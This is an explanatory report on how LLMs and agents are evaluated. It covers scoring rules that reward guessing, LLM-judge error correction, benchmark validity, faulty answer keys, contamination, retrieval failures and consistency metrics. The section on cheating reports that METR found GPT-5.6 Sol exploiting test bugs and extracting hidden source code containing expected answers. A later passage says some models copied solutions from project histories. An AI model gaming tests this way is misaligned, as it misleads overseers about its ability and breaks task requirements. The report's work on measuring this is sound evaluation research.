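Exact matching is the most common way to score answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used exact matching at least in part and 40.7% used it alone. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a structured format such as JSON, so a model that knows the answer can still be marked wrong for a formatting error. Bean and colleagues advise testing the formatting skill separately and checking any code that extracts answers. Reading fifty of the replies that scored 0 is an easy way to start.

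The NAAIMES guide's scope excludes attack tests, many of the extra problems that agents raise, and the interpretation of results. An evaluator could follow the guide exactly, get a reproducible number, and still not know what the number means for a particular use. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by researchers who study the reliability of agents, makes the related objection to the NIST draft that accuracy alone is not enough.

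### How scoring treats a refusal

Ordinary accuracy scoring gives "I don't know" zero points, the same as a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this rewards guessing. If a model has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ points on average and declining earns none, so guessing raises the expected score however small $p$ is. Developers select and tune models partly by such scores, which favours models that guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for declining.

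Some school exams deal with this by taking points off for errors. With a penalty of $L$ points, answering earns on average

$$p - L(1-p), \quad\text{which is above zero only when}\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

A penalty of 1 makes a guess worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

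On a test of 100 questions, model A might get 70 right and 30 wrong, while model B gets 60 right and 10 wrong and declines the other 30. A has the higher accuracy, 70% to 60%. If each correct answer earns one point and each error loses three, A scores 70 − 90 = −20 and B scores 60 − 30 = +30. The two tie at 55 when the penalty is half a point, and B leads at any larger penalty.

Kalai and colleagues thought it impractical for a general benchmark to base the penalty on real harm, because harm depends on the application and its users. An organisation testing one use case knows both. Suppose a correct answer from the maintenance assistant saves €10 of an engineer's time, a wrong one costs €300, and a refusal sends the technician to the engineer as before. The penalty is then 30, and the assistant should answer only when it is at least 97% likely to be right. With that penalty, A scores −830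 and B scores −240. B is still better than A, but both are worse than having no assistant, which would score zero.

Real models show the same reversal. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it gets more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

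The paper also tests four larger models released in the second half of 2025, first as normal and then with a consistency check, in which the model answers twice, compares its answers, and declines to answer if they disagree. The paper reports scores with no penalty for wrong answers and with a one-point penalty, so the difference between the two scores is the share of wrong answers. The table shows the resulting percentages, which may be off by one percentage point because of rounding.

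| Model | Right / wrong / declined | With the consistency check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 |

Gemini 3 Pro's results with and without the check almost exactly match those of the invented pair B and A, respectively. The check removed two-thirds of the model's errors, but would make it look worse on an accuracy leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.5 came last on accuracy, but it moves narrowly into second place when each error loses a point, because it declined to answer a third of the questions.

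Kalai and colleagues then stated the scoring rule in the prompt. With a one-point penalty, this alone raised Grok 4's score from 2 to 22 points per 100 questions. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than declining every question. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold in their prompts. An organisation could put one in its application's standing instructions, and should then test the application with it in place.

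Results for newer models look similar, though the evidence is thinner. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, answered 57% of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis. That was the highest accuracy yet, but the site also reports a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. If that rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined, then GPT-5.5 answered a little under 40% of all questions wrongly and declined about 5%.

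Other tests ask only questions that have no answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, published in July 2026, asked 57 models to classify 200 invented species of microbe and told them they could reply "NA" for unknown ones. The models replied "NA" 66% of the time and made up a classification 33.6% of the time. The rate of made-up answers ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for a small Llama model. GPT-5 correctly declined 97.5% of these questions, although it declined only about 7% on SimpleQA. The permission to reply "NA" probably helped, and an invented name may be easier to recognise than a gap in real knowledge. A program that always printed "NA" would get a perfect score, so this test needs to be paired with questions that do have answers.

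### How scoring treats cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published three very different results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from one set of runs. The test has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR uses the test to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

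METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
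|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given; beyond the test's reliable range |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon.

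The right rule depends on the claim. A company deciding whether to give the model coding work should count cheating as failure, because the model broke a requirement of the task and its code may not work outside the test. Capability is harder to judge, because a run in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. The standard rule may therefore understate its ability. METR used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats, so another evaluator could get a different result even with the same rule.

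### LLM judges and their mistakes

Exact matching can't grade a summary or a letter of advice, and people grade slowly. Many evaluators therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs. A judge can pass a wrong answer or fail a good one. If $w$ is the true share of wrong answers, $c$ the share of those that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of good answers that it wrongly fails, the judge reports a failure rate of

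$$r = cw + f(1-w)$$

Suppose 2% of answers are wrong, and the judge marks 90% of the wrong answers and 3% of the correct ones as wrong. The measured error rate is then $0.90\times2\%+0.03\times98\%=1.8\%+2.94\%$, or about 4.7%. That is more than twice the true rate, and over 60% of the answers the judge marks wrong are correct.

An evaluator who knows $c$ and $f$ can reverse the calculation:

$$w=\frac{r-f}{c-f}=\frac{4.74\%-3\%}{90\%-3\%}=2\%$$

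*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the judge's two rates from a calibration set, which consists of answers graded by both people and the judge. These estimates are uncertain, and the correction can magnify that uncertainty. If the 3% comes from the judge failing six of 200 good answers, the Wilson interval for $f$ runs from 1.4% to 6.4%. The corrected failure rate is 3.8% when $f$ is 1.4% but negative when $f$ is 6.4%, so the true rate could be close to zero.

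Estimating the judge's false-alarm rate $f$ to within 0.4 points either way would take about 7,000 good answers graded by people. With that much human grading, the evaluator could measure a 2% failure rate to within about 0.3 points without a judge. This correction saves little work in estimating the failure rate when failures are rarer than the judge's false alarms. The judge is still useful for finding failures. In 1,000 answers it would flag about 47, including 18 of the 20 bad ones, and a person would have to read only the flagged answers.

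Recent studies suggest that a 3% false-alarm rate is optimistic for some tasks. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, had two of its authors regrade GPT-4o's answers. They agreed with the LLM judge on 88.3% of them. The judge failed 15% of the answers that they accepted, sometimes because an answer was consistent with the facts but lacked detail. In almost all the disagreements the judge was stricter, so they did not cancel out, and the judge passed 62.1% of the answers while the human graders passed 72.0%.

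Other judges are too lenient. *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, compared four LLM judges with human labels. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable replies, and ChatGPT did the opposite. Fanar's missed violations outnumbered its false flags by at least fourteen to one without worked examples in the prompt, and by about five to one with them. Fanar's safety filter also stopped it from grading many of the replies that violated human rights. If an evaluator drops the cases that a judge doesn't grade, the failure count may leave out the worst replies.

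The same judge's error rates can also differ between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one calibration set for several models without justification. Suppose two models each get 2% of answers wrong, but the judge wrongly fails 3% of the first model's good answers and 5% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes more tersely. If the evaluator corrects both results using the judge's error rates on the first model, the estimated share of wrong answers is 2% for the first model and 4.3% for the second. The paper recommends reporting the judge's error rates with confidence intervals and saying whether each model has its own calibration.

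Calibration also assumes that the human labels are correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if they aren't, the estimated rates describe the judge's agreement with the human graders. This matters most when failures are rare. If 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a grader spots all 20 but also mislabels 2% of the 980 good ones, about half of the answers labelled wrong are good. A judge that catches 90% of errors will then appear to catch only 47%, provided its mistakes are unrelated to the grader's. The paper shows how to correct for this when the human error rates are known and the two sets of mistakes are independent, given the true answer. Independence is doubtful when an error is subtle enough to fool both the judge and the grader.

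Sometimes the labels and the judge measure different things. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), the labels recorded whether an answer had adopted one planted false claim, while the judges checked for any factual error against the source passages. People reviewed 25 of the judges' apparent false alarms. In 22, the judge had found a different, genuine error, and none of the 25 was clearly a false alarm. Calibrating the judges against those labels would have wrongly excluded genuine errors from the result.

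A majority vote among several judges helps only if the judges make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined how LLM judges graded 84 cases that a specialised grading model had got wrong with high confidence. The LLM judges repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 repeats were expected. One possible explanation the paper considers for such shared errors is that the written criterion clearly points to one answer and the human label departs from it. In that case, the evaluator needs to recheck the criterion and the label, and adding more judges won't help.

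### Whether the test measures what its name claims

Even with perfect grading, a benchmark can measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, which also tries to measure traits nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

Bean and colleagues studied this in a review for which 29 experts examined benchmarks published between 2018 and 2024. Of these benchmarks, 78.2% included a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their items from readily available data. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About half came with some evidence that they measured what they were supposed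 to.

An exam written for people may not represent the problems an LLM will face. AIME, a mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Bean and colleagues note that a good AIME score wouldn't predict performance on problems with larger numbers, where LLMs struggle. They judge GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, generally valid as a test of school mathematics but less valid as a test of general logical reasoning. The problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a low score doesn't show which skill the model lacks. Models do markedly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because the originals had leaked into their training data.

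The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some of the most influential. When two reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general finding that nearly every paper had at least one weakness.

Bean and colleagues rely mainly on expert judgement and a checklist. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) looks for statistical evidence in the scores themselves. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the others, which is *convergent validity*. The scores should also be less closely related to those on tests of other abilities, which is *discriminant validity*. The simplest way to express both is a latent factor model:

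$$\text{score}_{m,b}=\lambda_b\times\text{ability}_m+\text{error}_{m,b}$$

Here $m$ is the model under test, $b$ is the benchmark, and $\lambda_b$ is how strongly that benchmark's scores depend on the shared ability. If a benchmark named after mathematical reasoning had a $\lambda_b$ near zero, it would be measuring something else.

Comparing benchmarks with each other can expose one that doesn't belong with the rest, but it can't establish what the rest have in common. Five mathematics benchmarks would also agree if all five had leaked into the training data or rewarded skill at multiple-choice questions. Agreement also doesn't show that any of the benchmarks predicts how well the maintenance assistant will answer technicians. To find that out, the organisation would have to compare benchmark scores with results on its own requests. Only 31.2% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed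 came with any comparison to a more realistic setting.

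## Audits of data: test sets and source documents

A test of the maintenance assistant depends on the engineer's set of questions and reference answers, and on the library of procedures that the assistant searches. Any errors in the questions or reference answers distort the measured failure rate, while errors in the procedures cause real failures.

### What audits of test sets have found

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that developers have used since 2024 to compare AI coding systems. Each task comes from a problem reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, then writes a change. It passes if the change satisfies automated tests that the model can't see. Three experts independently reviewed every task before OpenAI released the set.

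By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported. At least 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem report, so a working solution with a different function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the report left out. One report described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

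OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because a model often failed them, so the 59.4% found to be faulty is not an estimate for the whole set. But it means that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are faulty. If no model could solve those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and faulty tasks would account for about six in seven of the best model's failures.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. AI agents that could run the code then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher reviewed their findings and judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the set). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task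 and counted 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, but the true share could be higher because the 445 tasks that the filter passed got no such review. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. That count excludes tasks that are too easy to pass, so it covers a narrower category than OpenAI's.

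For 9.4% of the set, or about 69 tasks, the fault the engineers named most often was weak tests, which let incomplete work pass. The best model passed 80.3% of the set, or about 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 tasks are sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken tasks. Weak tests could explain up to 69 of those. On the others, unless the engineers misjudged the task, the model probably met an unstated requirement by guessing it or by having seen the solution.

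Expert authorship doesn't prevent errors either. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the very hard problems in FrontierMath, which the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. People then checked the problems, and the changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model's score rose while the rankings stayed similar. The old version therefore ranked the models fairly well but overstated their failure rates, which risk assessments depend on.

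### Why a wrong answer key matters most when failures are rare

Suppose that a share $k$ of the reference answers is wrong and that the system's true failure rate is $w$. Scoring works normally on the sound items. On the others, a correct answer doesn't match the reference, and a wrong answer rarely does, because the system would have to make the same mistake as the author. If such coincidences never happen, every bad item counts as a failure, and the measured rate is

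$$r = w(1-k) + k$$

This is the earlier formula for an LLM judge, with a judge that catches every error and wrongly fails a share $k$ of the good answers. With 5% of the key wrong, it gives:

| True failure rate | Measured failure rate | Measured ÷ true |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 43.0% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 14.5% | 1.5 |
| 1% | 6.0% | 6 |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 51 |

The measured rate cannot fall below 5%, however good the system is. If one system fails on 1% of questions and another on 0.1%, their results on a 200-question test would differ by fewer than two failures on average, a difference that chance could easily hide.

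In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of bad questions in samples from older benchmarks. Developers had largely stopped using these benchmarks because they believed that models' remaining errors were mostly due to bad questions. The researchers gave each question to several leading LLMs and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong reference answers and removed questions with no clear answer, such as a problem that began with ten cattle stalls and later referred to twenty.

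On SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, the models' average failure rate fell from 6.3% to 1.6% after cleaning. On the school mathematics set GSM8K, it fell from 3.4% to 1.9%. But on a test of what pronouns refer to, bad items caused only 10% of the failures, so an evaluator can't correct every score by a standard amount. Some of the remaining failures were on very easy questions. Most of the models, which date from January 2025 or earlier, failed to identify "it" as the coffee when told that somebody had stirred coffee with a pen and that "it got full of ink".

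When the failure rate is low, reading every failure takes little time. A test of 200 questions with a measured failure rate of 6% produces 12 failures. This check, like the one by Vendrow and colleagues, removes false failures but misses wrong answers that match a wrong key, so somebody should also read a random sample of the passes. Reviewers should work out their own answer before they look at the reference or at an AI system's opinion. OpenAI had its engineers judge each SWE-bench Pro task before they read the automated analysis.

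An answer key that was correct when checked can later become wrong. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, rechecked the reference answers to questions about current facts that models had apparently got wrong. In 76% of the annotation errors they found, the answer had changed since it was recorded, and in another 10% the source page no longer supported it. A torque value in an answer key will also become wrong when the manufacturer changes it in the manual.

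### Contamination

*Contamination* means that test items, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. The score may then reflect memory of the test, which won't help with new questions. Broken tasks can expose contamination, because a model shouldn't be able to pass them without having seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One needed a parameter that the task description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that parameter and roughly which software release had introduced it.

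OpenAI then tested for contamination directly by having GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. For the strongest results, another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. Each of the three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Such reproduction is strong evidence of contamination, but a model that reproduces nothing may still have trained on the task.

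Statistical detectors look for subtler traces. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three:

- **LLM Dataset Inference** compares how well the model predicts the text of the test items with how well it predicts similar text that it has never seen. If the two texts differ in style, the method can mistake that difference for training.
- **Post-Hoc Dataset Inference** has another model write the comparison text, which avoids the need for unseen text but takes more data than most benchmarks contain.
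- **CoDeC** places another item from the same benchmark before each one. The extra item usually helps a model that hasn't seen the benchmark, so a drop in confidence suggests that it has.

Only 201 of 335 results from tests for training-data contamination were correct. One experiment used models with public training data and limited each text sample to 2,000 documents. Dataset Inference was right in 28 of 32 cases when it had suitable unseen text for comparison, and Post-Hoc Dataset Inference was right in 12. CoDeC reported contamination in all 32, although half of the samples had not been in the training data. All three methods also need the probabilities that the model assigns to each piece of text, which an organisation renting a model may not get. A correct result can also become outdated. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a later collection of web pages for training may include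 a benchmark that is clean today.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measures how much contamination raises a score. Singh created 2,048 programming tasks, each with four options and no way to work out the right one without having seen the answer. For each model and programming language, Singh trained two versions, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, so every task had one version that had seen its answer and one that hadn't. Without exposure, accuracy was about 25%, as expected from guessing. Exposure raised it by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. Rewording the tasks left almost all of the gain in place, and restructuring them left 2.8 to 5.6 points. These results show that rewording leaked questions is not enough to remove the effect of contamination, but the numbers won't transfer to other models, since the tasks were artificial and training repeated each answer 64 times.

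A model can also find the answers during the test. The firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

The most reliable protection against contamination is to keep the test data away from developers. NIST (2026) has published a road map for the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, a programme that does this. Data owners supply an unpublished dataset and a task, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests itself and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme started on 27 July with vision-language models, which process images as well as text. It had three tasks, in quantum science,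 genomics and video analysis, and results from a single model. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on other data and tasks, so a company can't yet learn much from the programme about its customer service assistant.

A private test can still have wrong answers in its answer key. Nearly all FrontierMath problems are private, which probably made their errors harder for outsiders to notice. Who has access to a private test also matters. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it. An organisation that writes questions from its own unpublished documents starts with a test that models haven't been trained on, but it should check whether its contract lets the vendor train on the prompts it sends.

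### Faults in the documents an application uses

The maintenance assistant answers from documents that software fetches for it, a technique called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). The software divides the library into passages and turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It turns the technician's question into a list of numbers too, finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and puts a few of those passages into the prompt. The model then writes its answer from the question and those passages.

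In *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) tested how models answer when the passages they are given are wrong. They turned 14,042 exam questions into short reference articles that contained the answers, and had an LLM write 12 faulty versions of each article. Five models then answered 700 of the questions with no articles, with sound ones, and with each type of fault.

Real libraries more often contain an old fact next to its replacement. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this with 100 questions about facts stored in an AI agent's memory. For 63 of the questions, the memory contained conflicting statements. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) used web sources that disagree and measured how often Gemini 2.5 Flash responded in a way that suited the disagreement, for example by presenting both sides of a disputed question.

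| Fault in the documents | Error rate without it | Error rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| No documents (exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B) | 1.4% | 57.7% |
| Wrong facts in the documents (same questions and model) | 1.4% | 73% |
| Old and current facts together, about 4 statements fetched | 8% | 44% |
| Old and current facts together, about 33 statements fetched | 3% | 65% |
| Sources with conflicting opinions | 22% | 64% |

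The small Llama model did worse with wrong documents than with none. The test was severe because the search could return only faulty articles, leaving the model no correct passage to compare them with. Across the models, 25% to 72% of the answers that were right with sound documents were no longer right when the documents stated a wrong answer.

Irrelevant filler and mistyped numbers did much less damage, since a model can often rely on what it learned in training. Among the earlier studies that Yang and colleagues review, some found that irrelevant text distracts models, and one found that it can help in certain positions. When Yang and colleagues altered numbers, they left the correct answer intact. Mistyped numbers could do more damage in a maintenance manual, where the mistyped number may itself be the answer.

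The last three rows of the table compare different questions, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty. The memory study also includes a cleaner comparison, in which the model answered the same 63 conflict questions with both amounts of text. Fetching more text raised the error rate from 44% to 65%, even though the current fact was present every time. All 41 wrong answers with the larger amount gave the old fact. On questions without a conflict, fetching more text slightly improved accuracy. A tester who tunes the search on a library without conflicts could therefore choose a setting that does badly on a real library that contains them.

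Telling the model to trust the newest document only partly protects it from misleading ones. Hu and colleagues found that in two existing tests nearly all the misleading documents were older than the correct one, so a model could pass by choosing the newest. In real searches, a newer document may answer a slightly different question, such as when the latest bulletin in the maintenance library is about another pump.

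### Tracing a wrong answer to its cause

An organisation can't fix a wrong answer until it knows whether the document, the search or the model caused it. Hu and colleagues automated much of this diagnosis by checking what the search returned and then rerunning the model on selected documents. Suppose the assistant gives 40 N·m for the pump's cover bolts and the reference answer is 45. With two checks added at the start for a company's own library, the method runs as follows:

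1. Compare the reference answer with the manufacturer's current manual. If 40 is right, the test is wrong.
2. Look for a passage in the library that gives 45. If there isn't one, the document is missing or out of date.
3. Check whether the search returned that passage. If it didn't, read the search query. A query that named the wrong pump is the fault of whatever wrote it, often the model. If the query was good, the search failed.
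4. Give the model only the correct passage. If it still answers 40, it has misread the passage.
5. Give it the correct passage together with everything else that the search returned. If it answers correctly in step 4 and wrongly here, the other documents misled it.

Steps 4 and 5 are worth running even when the search failed, because fixing the search may only reveal a second fault. Each rerun also needs repeating, because answers vary. If the model misreads the correct passage 30% of the time, a single attempt at step 4 will succeed 70% of the time and lead testers to blame the other documents instead. Ten attempts would all succeed only about 3% of the time.

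The automated labels agreed closely with human ones (0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Hu and colleagues applied the method to failures by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate of 13 models on their questions. The most common cause was the one in step 5, where the models had the evidence they needed but conflicting documents misled them. Better search alone would not have fixed those failures. The questions were about fast-changing public facts, so a company with a small, stable library may find a different pattern.

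### Why one bad document causes many identical failures

Suppose the library's procedure for the cover bolts is out of date, 3% of technicians' questions are about those bolts, and the assistant repeats the old torque nine times out of ten. Then 27 of every 1,000 answers will give the same wrong torque. A model that misreads passages at random could also make 27 errors, but they would be scattered across procedures and would often change between runs.

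The consistency check described earlier catches many of the scattered errors, since the model's two answers will often differ. It won't catch the old torque value, because both answers will usually be 40 N·m. An LLM judge that grades answers against the same library will also accept that value.

A random sample of questions can also miss a bad document. If one question in 1,000 concerns a particular procedure, a test of 200 questions has an 82% chance of including none about it. It is more efficient to check the documents directly, starting with those that the search returns most often. Counting outdated procedures is less informative, since 1% of the library could affect 10% of the answers or none. Bad documents can cause errors without an attacker, although somebody could plant one deliberately.

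A single correction can remove all 27 failures, but the old version of the document must also be removed from the search index. Otherwise the assistant will find both torque values and may still choose the old one.

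## Repeated and disturbed runs: measuring robustness and resilience

Testers usually ask each question in a fixed set once, in one wording, with every tool working. Real users repeat questions, word them differently, and sometimes ask while a database is down. Testers can imitate this by running a task several times, then changing the wording, data format or state of the tools, and comparing the results.

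Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, did so with 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that need web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. They scored the agents on twelve metrics in four groups:

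| Dimension | What it covers | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs go the same way | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | How well accuracy holds under a disturbance | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
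| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | Share of tasks with no violation, severity of violations |

### Repeating the same task

Each agent attempted each task five times. Let $\hat p_t$ be the share of runs of task $t$ that succeeded. The variance of those pass/fail results is $\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)$, which is never more than 1/4. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives a score between 0 and 1, and outcome consistency is the average over all $T$ tasks:

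$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-4\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)\right]=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

A task scores 1 for outcome consistency if the agent succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five. It scores 0.36 if the agent succeeds in four runs and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks therefore has perfect outcome consistency. An agent with a 60% chance of solving each task has the same accuracy, but its consistency score is close to zero in the long run.

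An erratic agent looks more consistent than it is when it is measured over only five runs. A task with a 50% chance of success has a true consistency of zero, but its consistency score from five runs averages 0.2, because the results often split unevenly by chance. The overestimate is largest for the least consistent agents, so the measured differences between models are smaller than the true ones.

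For many uses, the important number is the chance that every run succeeds. If an agent has a 90% chance of solving a task and the runs are independent, its chance of solving the task eight times in a row is $0.9^8$, or 43%. The chance that at least one of the eight runs succeeds is above 99.9999%. A benchmark that reports the best of several attempts therefore measures something very different from what a customer gets.

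The 43% applies to a single task that the agent has a 90% chance of solving on each run. An agent that averages 90% over many tasks might always solve nine tasks in ten and never solve the tenth, so it would pass all eight runs on 90% of tasks. From the average alone, we can tell only that the share of tasks passed on all eight runs lies between 43% and 90%. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting how often all the repeats succeed, and checking that each repeat also left the stored data correct and had no side effects.

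Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all 15 models. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, possibly because larger models can approach a task in more ways. The study set randomness to zero in every model whose provider allowed it. The remaining variation in those models came from sources such as rounding differences, which depend on how busy the provider's servers are. An organisation that runs its model with more randomness could see less consistency than the study measured. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, don't offer the setting and ran at their defaults, so their results are not quite comparable with those of the other models.

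Two further metrics compare the mix and the order of the agent's actions across runs. Suppose it searches, reads and then edits on one run, but reads, searches and then edits on the next. The mix is identical, which scores 1. The order matches in one of three places, which scores 0.33. The agents scored much higher on mix than on order. Whether that is a problem depends on the use. An auditor who has to reconstruct how an agent reached a refund decision would want the same steps every time, but a brainstorming tool would be worse if it always took the same path.

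The last consistency metric measures how much time, money or tool use varies across runs. It divides the standard deviation by the mean and converts the result to a score that falls as the variation grows. Resource use varied widely on GAIA, and for most models it became less predictable as tasks got harder. Gemini models and many of the Claude models took far more actions on hard tasks than on easy ones.

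### Changing the wording and the data format

For robustness, Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy under a disturbance by accuracy without it, and count any ratio above 1 as 1. They use the same formula for tool faults, changes to the environment and reworded prompts:

$$R_{\text{fault}}=\min\!\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\text{Acc}_0},1\right),\quad R_{\text{env}}=\min\!\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{env}}}{\text{Acc}_0},1\right),\quad R_{\text{prompt}}=\min\!\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{prompt}}}{\text{Acc}_0},1\right)$$

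A fall in success rate from 90% to 81% gives a ratio of 0.9, and so does a fall from 40% to 36%. But failures nearly double in the first case, from 10 to 19 per 100 tasks, and rise only from 60 to 64 in the second. The ratio is reasonable for comparing how sensitive two agents are, but estimating risk requires the failure rate under the disturbance.

The ratio can also hide changes that cancel out. If rewording breaks eight tasks and fixes eight others, accuracy stays the same and the ratio is 1, although 16 users would have received a different result. Comparing the two conditions task by task would reveal this. Chance also matters on a benchmark as small as τ-bench, where one task is worth 3.8 percentage points. Even a harmless disturbance will sometimes lower accuracy, and because the formula doesn't count increases, the average ratio ends up slightly below 1.

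The rewording test used five versions of each task, which GPT-4o wrote to imitate hurried typing, with abbreviations, typing errors and missing words. On τ-bench, the simulated customer also wrote in a similar style for the rest of the conversation.

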